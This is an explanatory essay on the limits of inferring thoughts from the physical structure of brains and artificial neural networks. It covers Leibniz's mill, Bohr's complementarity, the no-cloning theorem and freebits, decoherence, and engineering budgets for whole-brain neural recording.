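# Limits on inferring thoughts from the physical structure of brains and artificial networks

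## What it would mean to read a mind from its physical structure

People usually learn what others think from what they say and do. Philosophers, neuroscientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether someone could instead examine the physical structure of a brain, or of an artificial network that does some of the same work, and tell from that alone what the person or network believes, remembers or intends. The answer depends partly on what instruments can measure and partly on what a thought is, and the two kinds of difficulty are easy to confuse.

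### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive in *Monadology*, a short treatise he began in 1714. He asked his reader to picture the machine enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it, as one walks into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another" (in Donald Rutherford's 1997 revision of the English text) and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances without parts, which he called monads, and not to machines.

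Leibniz's opponents held that matter has only size, shape and motion. In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Lodge reconstructs his argument against them from the premises that nobody can explain perception in those terms and that a body has only the properties that follow from its nature. Leibniz concludes that matter as they describe it does not perceive. The mill illustrates how few properties the mechanist can use to explain perception, but it adds no premise to the argument.

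Duncan remarks in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is less clear why anyone should grant the premise. He thinks Leibniz relies on an intuition, in which the reader tries and fails to see how moving parts could add up to a perception. Leibniz himself gave the obvious reply in 1702, when he wrote that failing to conceive of a thing does not prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason. Lodge leans towards a different reading, in which the argument rests on Leibniz's definition of perception as a state that represents many things in something undivided. A machine always divides into parts, so on this definition it could not perceive. This argument is better, but it assumes that only an undivided thing can represent anything, which a present-day neuroscientist has little reason to accept. So the mill probably does not show that machines cannot think.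 But a materialist can still recognise the problem of the visitor, who has watched every part at work and has no idea what the machine is thinking about.

Leibniz also assumed that a visitor could walk into the machine without damaging it or changing how it runs. Investigators cannot assume this of real brains, and the story combines three questions that need separate answers. Can anyone observe the parts of a living brain in fine detail without changing how it works? Can anyone change a chosen part and get the intended result? Would observing or changing the parts reveal what the brain's owner thinks? An investigator with perfect access might still be as baffled as the visitor to the mill, while crude instruments might be enough to identify a few thoughts.

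Leibniz's visitor only looks, but interpretation also depends on being able to change things. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one can understand a mechanical clock by opening it and watching, but not the weather, a brain or an artificial neural network. To understand those, an investigator has to intervene by altering one part while holding the others fixed and seeing what follows. Otherwise the investigator can't tell a part that causes a behaviour from one that is merely active at the same time.

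### Neurons, synapses and spikes

These parts are mostly neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. A typical neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals out along a longer fibre called the axon. The axon passes its signal to another cell at a synapse. The signal that travels down the axon is a spike, or action potential, a brief pulse of voltage that happens either in full or not at all.

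At most synapses in mammals, a chemical transmitter carries the signal across the gap between cells, rather than the spike itself. When the spike reaches the end of the axon, calcium flows in, and small spheres filled with transmitter fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter drifts across and binds to receptors on the far side, which pushes the receiving cell towards firing or away from it. That cell combines the input from all its synapses and either fires or does not fire. According to the medical reference work StatPearls (2025), the crossing takes about 0.5 to 1 millisecond, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

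The body of a neuron is usually some 10 to 25 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), but the details of a synapse are measured in nanometres, each a thousandth of a micrometre. *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks* (Kreshuk, Koethe and colleagues, 2014) gives 10 to 20 nanometres for the gap, 40 to 50 for the spheres of transmitter and as little as 100 for the thickness of an axon. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything finer than about 200 nanometres, as *Mapping mammalian synaptic connectivity* notes, so tracing all the connections has required electron microscopes. Neurons and synapses are also densely packed. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) puts the density in mouse cortex at one neuron for every cube of tissue 22 micrometres on a side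 and about one synapse for every cubic micrometre, which works out at roughly 11,000 synapses per neuron.

Suppose we built Leibniz's mill to these measurements by enlarging a human brain until a cell body 20 micrometres wide became a room five metres across. The finest axons would be cables two and a half centimetres thick, and the gap at a synapse would be a few millimetres wide. There would be a synapse in every 25-centimetre cube. The whole brain, if reshaped into a cube, would measure about 27 kilometres along each edge.

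Reading a mind from the activity of its neurons would also require fast measurements. A spike lasts about two milliseconds. Some neurons fire 500 times a second or more, and others less than once in ten seconds. Marblestone and colleagues therefore assume that sampling every neuron a thousand times a second would capture individual spikes.

### Structure and activity

A snapshot of a brain, however detailed, would show its static structure: which cells it contains, how they connect, and where its molecules are. A map of the neurons and the synapses between them is called a connectome. The snapshot would not show activity, the firing that changes from moment to moment. Structure heavily constrains activity, because a spike can only travel where there is a path for it, but the same wiring supports different patterns of firing when a person is reading, arguing or asleep.

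One experiment measured both activity and structure in the same piece of tissue. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) showed films to an awake mouse and recorded about 75,000 of its neurons with a microscope, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They then fixed the brain chemically, cut a block of about a cubic millimetre into nearly 28,000 slices, and spent six months photographing the slices with electron microscopes at a resolution of about four nanometres. The images contain more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The map came from a dead animal, and the team could not have obtained anything close to its detail while the mouse was watching the films.

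An artificial neural network has counterparts to both. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each unit computes one number from the numbers that reach it:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, usually the outputs of units in the previous layer. The w's are weights, which set how strongly and in which direction each input affects the total. The constant b shifts that total, f is some fixed function, and the result, a, is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights and constants, which in most systems then stay fixed, while the network computes new activations for every input. Weights are therefore roughly like synapses and activations like firing, though the likeness is loose because a weight is a single number and leaves out a synapse's chemistry and history.

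Anyone who holds the files of an artificial network can read every weight, record every activation, and change any of them and restore it afterwards without damage. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that interpreting a system from complete knowledge of its workings is an idle fantasy with humans but closer to a real task with AI. The difference between structure and activity still matters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a setting in which a language model receives another network's weights as text but cannot run that network, and likens the task to reading a program as opposed to observing a computation. Complete information also does not by itself provide understanding. Millière and Buckner observe that a language model could be written out as a single enormous mathematical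 function, but that the formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given case.

A very small network shows why. Suppose one unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and b equal to −1.5, and it outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. This fully describes its mechanism, but the inputs might stand for "it is a weekday" and "it is before five", or for two switches on a pump. Even the logical operation depends on the interpretation, since the unit computes "and" if 1 means true, but "or" if 0 means true. In a larger system, with a camera at one end and a motor at the other, far fewer readings would make sense, though how many would remain is disputed.

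### Vehicle, content and feeling

The example separates what philosophers call vehicle and content. A vehicle is a physical state that carries a content, such as a pattern of firing neurons or a set of activations, and the content is what the state is about. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes the vehicle as the part with the causal powers that produce behaviour. The vehicle of a note on a refrigerator is its ink, and a chemist could analyse the ink completely without learning what the note is about.

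Suppose Ruth believes that the bank closes at five. Her belief is a propositional attitude, a state that relates a person to something that may be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. Ruth could also hope that the bank closes at five, or fear it, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and she would behave differently in each case. If she believes it and has a cheque to pay in, she will leave her desk at half past four.

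To read this belief, one would have to identify the whole proposition and Ruth's attitude towards it. Finding that something in her head stands for the bank and something else for five o'clock would not be enough, because both would also be there if she thought that the bank opened at five, or that it closed at six and her train left at five. Chalmers makes the same point about AI, noting that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters too, because a goal and a belief can share a proposition and lead to opposite actions.

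Reading a mind from its physical structure also requires knowing where to look. Ruth believes that the bank closes at five even while she is asleep and not thinking about banks. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and call it occurrent when it is active, as when she looks at the clock and thinks of it. Chalmers suggests that in an artificial network dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. Similarly, Ruth's dispositional belief must rest on some lasting physical change, which neuroscientists call an engram when it stores a particular memory. A recording of her neurons firing might miss the belief unless somebody asked her about the bank. The division is less neat in a language model, because it can hold the bank's hours in its weights if it learned them in training, or only in its activations if a user has just typed them in.

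To get from vehicle to content, an investigator would need a theory of why a given physical state means what it does. Chalmers groups the leading proposals around two ideas. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a cell that fires reliably in the presence of edges represents edges. The second is that a state's meaning depends on its use, or what it goes on to cause, such as Ruth's getting up at half past four. The information approach works well for perception but less well for abstract matters like democracy. The use approach works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers thinks a theory will probably need both ideas, and that nobody has a complete one.

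Millière and Buckner argue that a system can carry information about something without representing it. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not represent the word. The same caution applies to all decoders, which are statistical models that predict from recorded brain activity what a person perceives, says or intends.

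The content of a thought is also distinct from what it feels like to have it. Leibniz distinguished perception, which represents things, from consciousness, and complained that Descartes's followers had overlooked the perceptions we are not aware of. Lodge takes this as evidence that the mill was never mainly about conscious experience, although people now often cite it that way. Ruth's belief has content all night but feels like nothing. Two people may both judge that the bank closes at five, one with indifference and the other in a panic. Chalmers expects consciousness to be harder to detect from physical facts than attitudes, since detecting it would take a scientific theory of how physical states give rise to experience. Some philosophers reply that nothing without consciousness has real beliefs. If they are right, one could still ask which states of an unconscious system play the role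 that beliefs and goals play in a person, which is a question about content.

### Four views

Four positions dominate the argument over whether anyone could read a mind in this way.

- Physics forbids the complete observation of a living brain, because a measurement that was fine enough would destroy or alter what it measured.
- No law of nature stands in the way, and what investigators lack is engineering: smaller, faster and gentler instruments.
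- Inner structure does not fix the content of some thoughts, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history (philosophers call this externalism).
- Successful prediction is all that reading a mind requires, so that if treating Ruth as someone who believes the bank closes at five reliably forecasts what she does, there is no further fact for the reader to uncover.

The claims about physics and engineering contradict each other only when they concern the same level of detail. Physics could rule out recording every molecule in a living brain, while recording every neural spike could require only better instruments. The important disagreement is then about how much detail a thought depends on, and physics alone will not settle that.

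Both of those claims are about access, so an externalist can accept either. The externalist would still want to know which bank Ruth has dealt with, even with a perfect record of her brain. Someone who thinks prediction is enough can also accept either claim, but which one is true matters less to them, since it may be possible to forecast Ruth's afternoon well without any data on her synapses.

Whether externalism fits with the prediction view depends on what is being predicted. Ruth might have a cell-for-cell duplicate who lives in a town that looks just like hers and has its own bank. At half past four both women would stand up, take their coats and turn left at the door. If the aim is to predict only their movements, the same interpretation works for both, and there seems to be no difference in their beliefs. An externalist says that their beliefs are about two different banks. A defender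 of the prediction view can agree if the predictions also cover where each woman will end up, but an interpreter who had only the two brains to go on could not make those predictions.

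## The view that physics prevents complete observation of a living mind

The classic argument that nobody could completely observe a living creature, or therefore its mind, appears in *Light and Life* (1933) by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr had helped to create quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms, and he suspected that its limits on measurement had a counterpart in biology. He first presented *Light and Life* as a lecture in August 1932, at the opening of a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen. The lecture was about whether physics could explain life, and he spoke only briefly about minds.

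### Bohr on atoms and organisms

Bohr began with light. When light from one source reaches a screen by two paths, it forms bright and dark bands, which only a wave picture explains. Yet light also delivers its energy in single packets, or quanta. If an experimenter blocks one path to be sure which way the light went, the bands disappear. Bohr called the two descriptions complementary, meaning that physicists need both, but the experiments that support them exclude each other. This happens because an instrument exchanges energy with whatever it measures. Physicists can ignore the exchange when they measure a large object, but when they measure an atom they can neither ignore it nor subtract it afterwards.

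Bohr argued that biologists cannot ignore quantum effects, even though animals are large, because organisms exploit atomic processes. A few quanta of light, perhaps only one, are enough to produce a visual impression. He expected other organs to be as sensitive as the eye, with some mechanism that amplifies very small events.

Bohr then compared atomic physics with biology. In the basic experiments of atomic physics, the experimenter controls the circumstances of each atom. Nobody can do this with an organism, which constantly takes in and expels matter, so that one cannot even say which atoms belong to it. Bohr thought that imposing enough control to learn the part each atom played would certainly kill the animal. He concluded that any experiment that keeps it alive must leave some uncertainty about its physical state, just enough to let the organism "hide its ultimate secrets from us".

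Bohr concluded that biologists should take life as an elementary fact, much as physicists take the existence of quanta. He was not proposing a vital force. He said that an organism's atoms, if anyone could follow them, would probably behave like atoms anywhere else. He also conceded that he could not draw a sharp line where physical ideas stop applying to living things. By 1955 he put the conclusion more strongly, telling the Royal Danish Academy to be prepared for any well-defined atomic description of how an organism functions to prove "incompatible with the display of life".

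The weakest step in the argument is the claim that measurement would kill the animal. An organism exchanges matter, so it is not a fixed list of atoms, but it does not follow that measuring them is fatal, and Bohr gave no calculation. In *Science and Humanism*, Erwin Schrödinger, another founder of quantum mechanics, described a version of the argument about predicting voluntary actions. Predicting what a man will do would require the position and velocity of every particle in his body, and obtaining them would scatter him so thoroughly that "not even a corpse would be left for burial". Schrödinger found this hard to fault but unsatisfying, because it gave no indication of how the barrier arose. He also noted that nobody could collect such data in practice even if quantum theory were false.

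A rough calculation shows how much the barrier depends on what the observer wants to know. By the uncertainty principle, locating a particle to within a distance Δx leaves its momentum with a spread of at least

Δp = ħ / (2Δx)

where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For a particle of mass m, this implies an energy of motion of at least (Δp)² / 2m. Let Δx be a hundredth of a nanometre, a small fraction of an atom's width. For an electron the minimum is then about 95 electronvolts, some 25 times the energy that binds two carbon atoms together. A whole carbon atom is about 22,000 times heavier, and its minimum is only 0.004 electronvolts, which is less than it already has from the warmth of the body. So an observer who located every electron this finely would indeed tear the man apart. One who only wanted to know where the atoms were need not, as far as this principle goes,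 although repeated measurements would add up and any real probe would do much more harm through radiation and heat.

### What Bohr said about psychology

Towards the end of the lecture, Bohr compared the physicist's difficulty with one in psychology. He said that the content of a mind always changes when its owner concentrates on any single feature of it. In a 1938 address, reprinted in *Atomic Physics and Human Knowledge*, he cited the old saying that people who try to analyse their emotions hardly possess them any longer. He added that the same point about observation arises in both atomic physics and psychology, but that he did not mean to suggest any closer relation between them.

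Bohr also rejected the idea, sometimes attributed to him, that the will acts on the body by steering atomic events that physics leaves to chance. He took the feeling of free will to be a feature of conscious life. He thought its physical counterpart lay in bodily functions that nobody could examine closely enough to apply even the statistical laws of atoms.

Bohr's comparison with psychology is about introspection. Ruth may find that her anxiety about getting to the bank in time fades when she examines it, because examining it is another mental activity that competes with the anxiety. Recording her neurons with an instrument would not require her attention, and it would change her anxiety only if it changed the neurons. Bohr's remark therefore gives no separate reason to think that an outside observer must alter a thought by reading it.

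### Delbrück and the gene

Max Delbrück, a young German physicist, based a research programme on the lecture. It started his interest in biology, according to the Nobel Prize's biography *Max Delbrück*, and he changed fields to look for complementarity in living things, according to the summary of an interview he gave at Caltech in 1978. After moving to California in 1937, he studied phages, viruses that infect bacteria and are about as simple as anything that reproduces. If ordinary physical explanation failed for life, the copying of genes seemed a likely place.

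It did not fail there. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out that DNA consists of two strands joined by pairs of chemical units, and that each unit pairs with only one kind of partner. Each strand determines the other, so a cell can copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. *Quantum Uncertainty, Quantum Play, Quantum Sorrow* quotes Delbrück later calling this "a ludicrously simple trick", along with a report that Bohr was disappointed too.

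Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA from X-ray images of extracted fibres, chemistry and model-building, without following the atoms of a living cell. This worked because DNA has the same architecture in every cell, so what a biologist learns from a dead sample holds for a live one. Bohr had assumed that explaining a vital function would require an atom-by-atom account of a particular organism as it performed that function, and for heredity he was wrong. Quantum mechanics still explains why DNA is stable, but as part of ordinary chemistry. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller has since pointed out that a large gap remains between genetic information and its biological meaning, but nobody has traced that gap to a limit on measuring atoms.

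The lesson applies only partly to minds. Neuroscientists can learn how memories form in general by examining tissue from many animals, most of them already dead. But Ruth's belief about the bank is a fact about one brain. A laboratory can read her genome by destroying a few thousand cells, because trillions of others contain copies. Her memories have no such copies. If they depended on a detail that no one could read without destroying it, the success of molecular biology would not help anyone read them.

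### The no-cloning theorem and freebits

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) quotes Bohr's remark about killing an animal and asks whether quantum mechanics puts interesting limits on an outsider's ability to scan, copy and predict a human brain. He can draw on the no-cloning theorem, which physicists proved long after Bohr's lecture. According to the theorem, no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state while leaving the original unchanged.

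The proof is short. Take a qubit, a quantum system with two distinguishable states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition, a combination of the two such as

|s⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩) / √2

Suppose a machine could copy any state onto a blank qubit |b⟩. It would then have to do this:

|0⟩|b⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|b⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a process acts on a combination of states by acting on each part and combining the results. Given |s⟩, the machine must therefore produce

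(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩) / √2

But two copies of |s⟩ would be

|s⟩|s⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩) / 2

These are different states, so the machine cannot exist.

The same algebra shows that the machine can copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ perfectly and fails only on combinations of them. Anything that comes in clearly distinguishable alternatives, such as the letters on a page or the bits of a computer program, can therefore be copied. The theorem also allows a quantum state to move from one place to another, provided that the original does not survive. But nobody can make a thousand copies of one unknown qubit and measure them all. An experimenter gets one attempt, which usually gives only partial information and changes the state.

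Aaronson is looking for a source of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no reliable way even to assign probabilities. He does not think quantum randomness alone would make people unpredictable in an interesting way, since physicists can give exact odds for random events such as the decay of a radioactive atom. He calls a qubit a freebit if even the most complete physical description possible leaves Knightian uncertainty about it. Freebits would owe their state to the initial conditions of the universe. Some might reach a brain unmeasured and be amplified there until they affected a decision. A predictor could not have copied them in advance.

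Aaronson conjectures that some of the qubits in nature are freebits, and that they may make certain events, possibly including some human decisions, impossible to predict even probabilistically with any technology, unless the predictor destroys the person. He says he remains sceptical, and argues only that the picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it. In his view, known physics and biology are consistent both with worlds in which an outsider could scan a brain and predict what it will do and with worlds in which no outsider could, and nobody yet knows which kind ours is. He also finds it unclear what should count as destroying the person, for example whether replacing each neuron with an equivalent microchip before making the prediction would count.

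Much of the question depends on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a clean digital abstraction layer. This would be a set of large-scale features that encode everything relevant to memory and cognition, behave like an ordinary digital computation, and are affected by quantum events, if at all, only as random noise with fixed probabilities. Digital computers are designed to have such a layer. If brains have one too, someone who copied those features would have enough information to predict the person as well as anyone could predict a computer with a random-number generator. Aaronson accepts that his picture would then be false.

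### How long quantum states last in a brain

One test of these ideas is how long a superposition could survive in warm, wet tissue. When water molecules or ions collide with a system in a superposition, their later motion depends on which state the system was in. After this process, called decoherence, the system behaves, for practical purposes, as though it were in one state or the other with ordinary probabilities.

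The physicist Max Tegmark estimated how fast decoherence happens in the brain in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have those ions on both sides at once. Tegmark calculated that collisions and electrical forces would destroy such a state in 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. He calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, protein tubes inside cells where Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff had proposed that a quantum computation gives rise to consciousness. Both times are far shorter than the processes that matter for thinking, which take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

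Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, objected that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. Using their own assumptions, they calculated decoherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for microtubules, and they argued that shielding by the surrounding water and proteins could extend these to the times the theory needs. This extension is speculative, since even 10⁻⁴ seconds is a twentieth of the duration of a single spike. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, conclude that the Penrose–Hameroff model is incompatible with decoherence, but they do not accept that Tegmark has ruled out every quantum account of the brain. Henry Stapp, whose reply (2000) has the same title as Tegmark's paper, holds that rapid decoherence does not undermine his own theory of how thoughts influence the brain, because the theory presupposes it. Kurita,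 in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, agrees that neurons cannot work as a quantum computer but denies that this makes the brain a classical network.

These disputes largely do not affect the figure for firing neurons, which matters most for reading thoughts. If a neuron is always, in effect, either firing or resting, then its state is like |0⟩ or |1⟩, and the no-cloning theorem does not prevent it from being copied. Decoherence is less of a problem for Aaronson's conjecture, which does not require a brain to sustain a superposition. A freebit could tip a neuron towards firing and cause it to fire, even if the freebit decohered immediately.

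### Copying a quantum brain by waiting

Gidney (2016), in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, argues that it might be possible to copy a person even if some lasting and important part of them did consist of quantum information. Any detail that affects the person's behaviour has to leave traces in the world, which someone can collect, and a detail that never affects anything outside itself can't change how the person behaves.

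Gidney's procedure starts by taking the brain apart and moving its n important qubits into a quantum computer, which the theorem permits because the original does not survive. An ordinary computer keeps a table of what is known about those qubits, which is nothing at first. The quantum computer then runs the simulated person. Whenever an operation changes the qubits, the ordinary computer makes the same change to the table. It also updates the table whenever the person's behaviour reveals something about the qubits. The table gradually converges on their true state. Gidney suggests that anything still hidden after a month probably has little effect on who the person is. The copier can then use the table as a blueprint.

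Gidney describes two things that could prevent complete observation of a brain. The first is the size of the table, which has 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns for n qubits. With only forty qubits it would have about 10²⁴ entries, and the table for a person with many more would be too large for any ordinary computer. The second is entanglement, a quantum link between systems that leaves neither with a complete state of its own. If people exchanged entangled qubits whenever they met, each meeting would add new unknowns and the table would never converge.

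A steady supply of freebits from outside would work in much the same way as the second defence, so Gidney's argument does not refute Aaronson. It does suggest that uncopyable detail could matter in a single decision, because a freebit that tips the decision and is then gone leaves the copier nothing to learn for next time. A belief, however, is used repeatedly. Every time Ruth leaves work early to reach the bank, answers a question about its hours, or looks at the clock and relaxes, she reveals a little more of the internal state that makes her do so. The procedure could not be used to observe her alive, since it begins by dismantling her brain, but it shows that the no-cloning theorem alone does not keep a belief private.

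### Whether thoughts depend on uncopyable detail

Limits on copying a mind or predicting its behavior need not apply to reading its thoughts. Suppose that a freebit determines whether Ruth leaves for the bank at half past four or answers one more email first. Nobody could have predicted which she would do, but in either case she believes that the bank closes at five, and someone who could interpret her synapses might find that belief there. The freebit helps to cause her action but is not part of the belief.

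An argument from physics to the privacy of thoughts therefore needs two premises. The first is that a living brain contains detail that nobody can measure or copy without destroying it. This is very likely true, at least for the exact quantum state of all its particles. The second is that what a person thinks depends on that detail, so that two brains could match in every feature that can be measured harmlessly and still hold different thoughts. The first premise is not enough on its own, because a note on a refrigerator also has an exact quantum state that nobody could copy, and anyone can read the note.

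There is little evidence for the second premise, and Bohr's observation about the exchange of matter counts against it. Ruth has known the bank's hours for years, while her body has replaced many of the molecules in her brain and heat has jostled all of them. Whatever stores the belief must survive these changes, which suggests coarser features such as which neurons connect and how strongly. A defender could answer that passing thoughts are more delicate than memories. But a passing thought that Ruth can report or act on has to influence her muscles, which it does through all-or-nothing spikes. Finer physical details might contribute to how a thought feels or which thought comes next, but it is harder to see how they could determine whether she is thinking about a bank or a bakery.

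Quantum mechanics gives no known reason why measurements of a brain's coarse features must fail. These features range from whole regions of tissue down to the numbers of particular molecules at a synapse, and they may still be extremely hard to measure in a living brain.

The view would revive if experimenters could erase or change a specific memory by scrambling quantum states in the brain while leaving its connections, molecules and patterns of firing intact. That would be direct evidence that mental content depends on the kind of detail that, under the no-cloning theorem, cannot be copied exactly. Aaronson's claim about prediction would gain support if people's choices followed no stable probabilities, even given a full record of the brain's larger-scale features, and if researchers found a plausible route by which undisturbed qubits reached the neurons involved. Failure to predict people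 would not be enough, because poor instruments and incomplete theories can also cause it.

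## The view that only engineering stands in the way

In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson described instruments that Leibniz's visitor could have used. He wrote that understanding a working brain in depth would take instruments small enough to fit inside or between neurons and able to report what they detect to receivers outside. They should be fast and precise, and should leave the brain unharmed. Dyson held that "no law of physics" rules such instruments out. Marblestone and colleagues quoted the passage at the start of their 2013 paper and then worked out what such instruments would have to do.

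Dyson's remark answers Bohr, but it does not establish much by itself. No law of physics forbids a bridge across the Atlantic either. Someone who thinks that only engineering stands in the way also has to show that a recorder can carry enough information to be useful without overheating the brain or displacing too much of its tissue.

### A budget for a mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons in 420 cubic millimetres. Suppose a recorder checks every neuron a thousand times a second and notes one bit each time, for a spike or no spike. It must then handle

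75,000,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 7.5 × 10¹⁰ bits per second

Any such device gives off heat, and warming of a few degrees can change how neurons fire. Marblestone and colleagues assume that brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage. Blood carries heat away faster as the tissue gets warmer, so a steady source of heat raises the temperature to a certain level and no further. For a mouse brain weighing half a gram, a source of about 40 milliwatts produces the 2 °C rise. The brain itself uses only about 15 milliwatts. Dividing the allowed power by the flow of data gives

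0.04 watts ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁰ bits per second) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit

or about half a picojoule. Thermodynamics sets a minimum cost for erasing a bit, called the Landauer limit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The allowance is more than a hundred million times larger, so the basic physics of information leaves plenty of room.

The electronics of 2013 used more energy than this budget allowed. One switching operation in a chip took about a thousandth of a picojoule, so the budget allowed some 500 operations per bit, but a complete device does far more than that. The radio tags that shops attach to goods used about 78 picojoules per bit, roughly 150 times the budget. Recording also requires amplifiers, because the voltage of a spike outside a neuron is tiny, and a low-noise amplifier needs a steady current. With one amplifier for every ten neurons, a mouse brain would need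 7.5 million of them, and even simple ones would give off about half a watt.

The recorder also takes up space. Marblestone and colleagues assume, as "a first guess", that it should displace no more than 1% of the brain, about four cubic millimetres in a mouse. Researchers had by then put 704 electrodes into a monkey's cortex, displacing less than 0.01% of the brain. Shape matters too, since a very thin sheet could do great harm if it cut the long fibres that connect brain regions.

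The data rate is also uncertain. One bit per millisecond is probably too little to distinguish spikes from noise, and recording the full shape of each spike would take about a hundred times more. On the other hand, most neurons are silent most of the time, so a device could compress the data before sending it. If p is the chance of a spike in a given millisecond, the information in a second of one neuron's firing is at most

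H = −1,000 × [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

For a neuron that fires five times a second, p is 0.005 and H is about 45 bits, about a twentieth of the 1,000 in the budget. The half-picojoule figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but it is so far above the Landauer limit that this hardly affects the argument from physics.

### What limits each kind of recorder

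An electrode detects the voltage that nearby neurons produce, which falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 28 micrometres of distance. If the noise is a hundredth as strong as the signal from an adjacent neuron, the electrode loses track of neurons at

28 × ln 100 ≈ 130 micrometres

About 130,000 electrodes would put every neuron in a mouse brain within range of at least one. But each electrode would pick up some 800 neurons at once, and an analyst would have to work out which neuron produced which spike. Marblestone and colleagues estimate, from the amount of information a noisy voltage trace can carry, that an analyst could separate at most around 100 neurons per electrode. The software of the time could separate about ten, so recording every neuron would take 7.5 million electrodes.

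The wires would fit. If each were 0.4 micrometres thick and ran four millimetres to the surface, together they would displace only 1% of the brain. Inserting them is harder because thin wires buckle when pushed. The brain also has a capillary roughly every 73 micrometres, so a dense array could cause a stroke. Marblestone and colleagues consider threading the wires through the capillaries, but blocking too many of them would also kill tissue.

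Optical methods, such as the glowing protein that Bae and colleagues used, avoid the wires. But brain tissue scatters visible light, which blurs the picture at depths beyond a few hundred micrometres. Two-photon microscopes get deeper by using infrared light, which scatters less. The protein glows only if two infrared photons hit it almost simultaneously, which happens only where the beam is focused, so all the light collected can be attributed to that spot. These microscopes reach 600 to 800 micrometres into the cortex, and three-photon versions reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to record, map and simulate brains.

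Two-photon microscopes need intense pulses of light, and most of that energy ends up as heat. Delivering one typical pulse to each neuron every millisecond would put about 10 watts into a mouse brain, 250 times the limit. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that using certain tiny semiconductor crystals as brighter markers could reduce this to about 0.1 watts. They also consider neurons that make their own light, as fireflies do. If the light were infrared, the whole brain would need to emit only about 0.0001 watts. Glowing would take perhaps a fifth of the energy each neuron can produce, which is taxing but not plainly impossible. Nobody had built such a marker in 2013.

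Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) needs no surgery, but the usual form for studying brain activity measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by a second or two and blur it over about a millimetre. Better chemical markers could improve on this, but only up to a limit set by the movement of water. The scanner detects signals from hydrogen nuclei in water molecules, which drift during the measurement. In a time t they move about √(6Dt), where D, the diffusion coefficient, is 2,300 square micrometres per second. In a tenth of a second they move about 37 micrometres, which is more than the roughly 22 micrometres between neurons in mouse cortex. Shorter measurements reduce the drift but leave much less signal. Better engineering will not remove this physical limit from MRI that uses water, but the limit does not apply to methods that use something else.

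Ultrasound also loses depth as it gains detail. At 100 megahertz it could resolve about 15 micrometres, but a centimetre of brain would weaken it a hundred-thousandfold. Lower frequencies pass through tissue more easily and could carry data from tiny implanted sensors to a receiver outside. Radio would work poorly for this in a mouse, because its waves are so long compared with the brain that many transmitters would interfere with one another.

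Marblestone and colleagues also discuss molecular recorders, which would store the data inside each cell. An enzyme would copy a known strand of DNA and make more mistakes when the neuron was active, and a laboratory could later sequence the copy and read the errors as a record of firing. Because every cell would have its own recorder, the method would cover the whole brain at once and give off little heat. However, copying enzymes move at slightly irregular speeds and drift out of step. Even 10,000 copies per cell would not time events to within ten milliseconds for longer than a few seconds unless some signal kept resynchronising the enzymes. Such a recorder might leave Ruth's thinking undisturbed all day, but a laboratory would have to extract the DNA from her brain tissue after her death to read it.

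### How far recording has come

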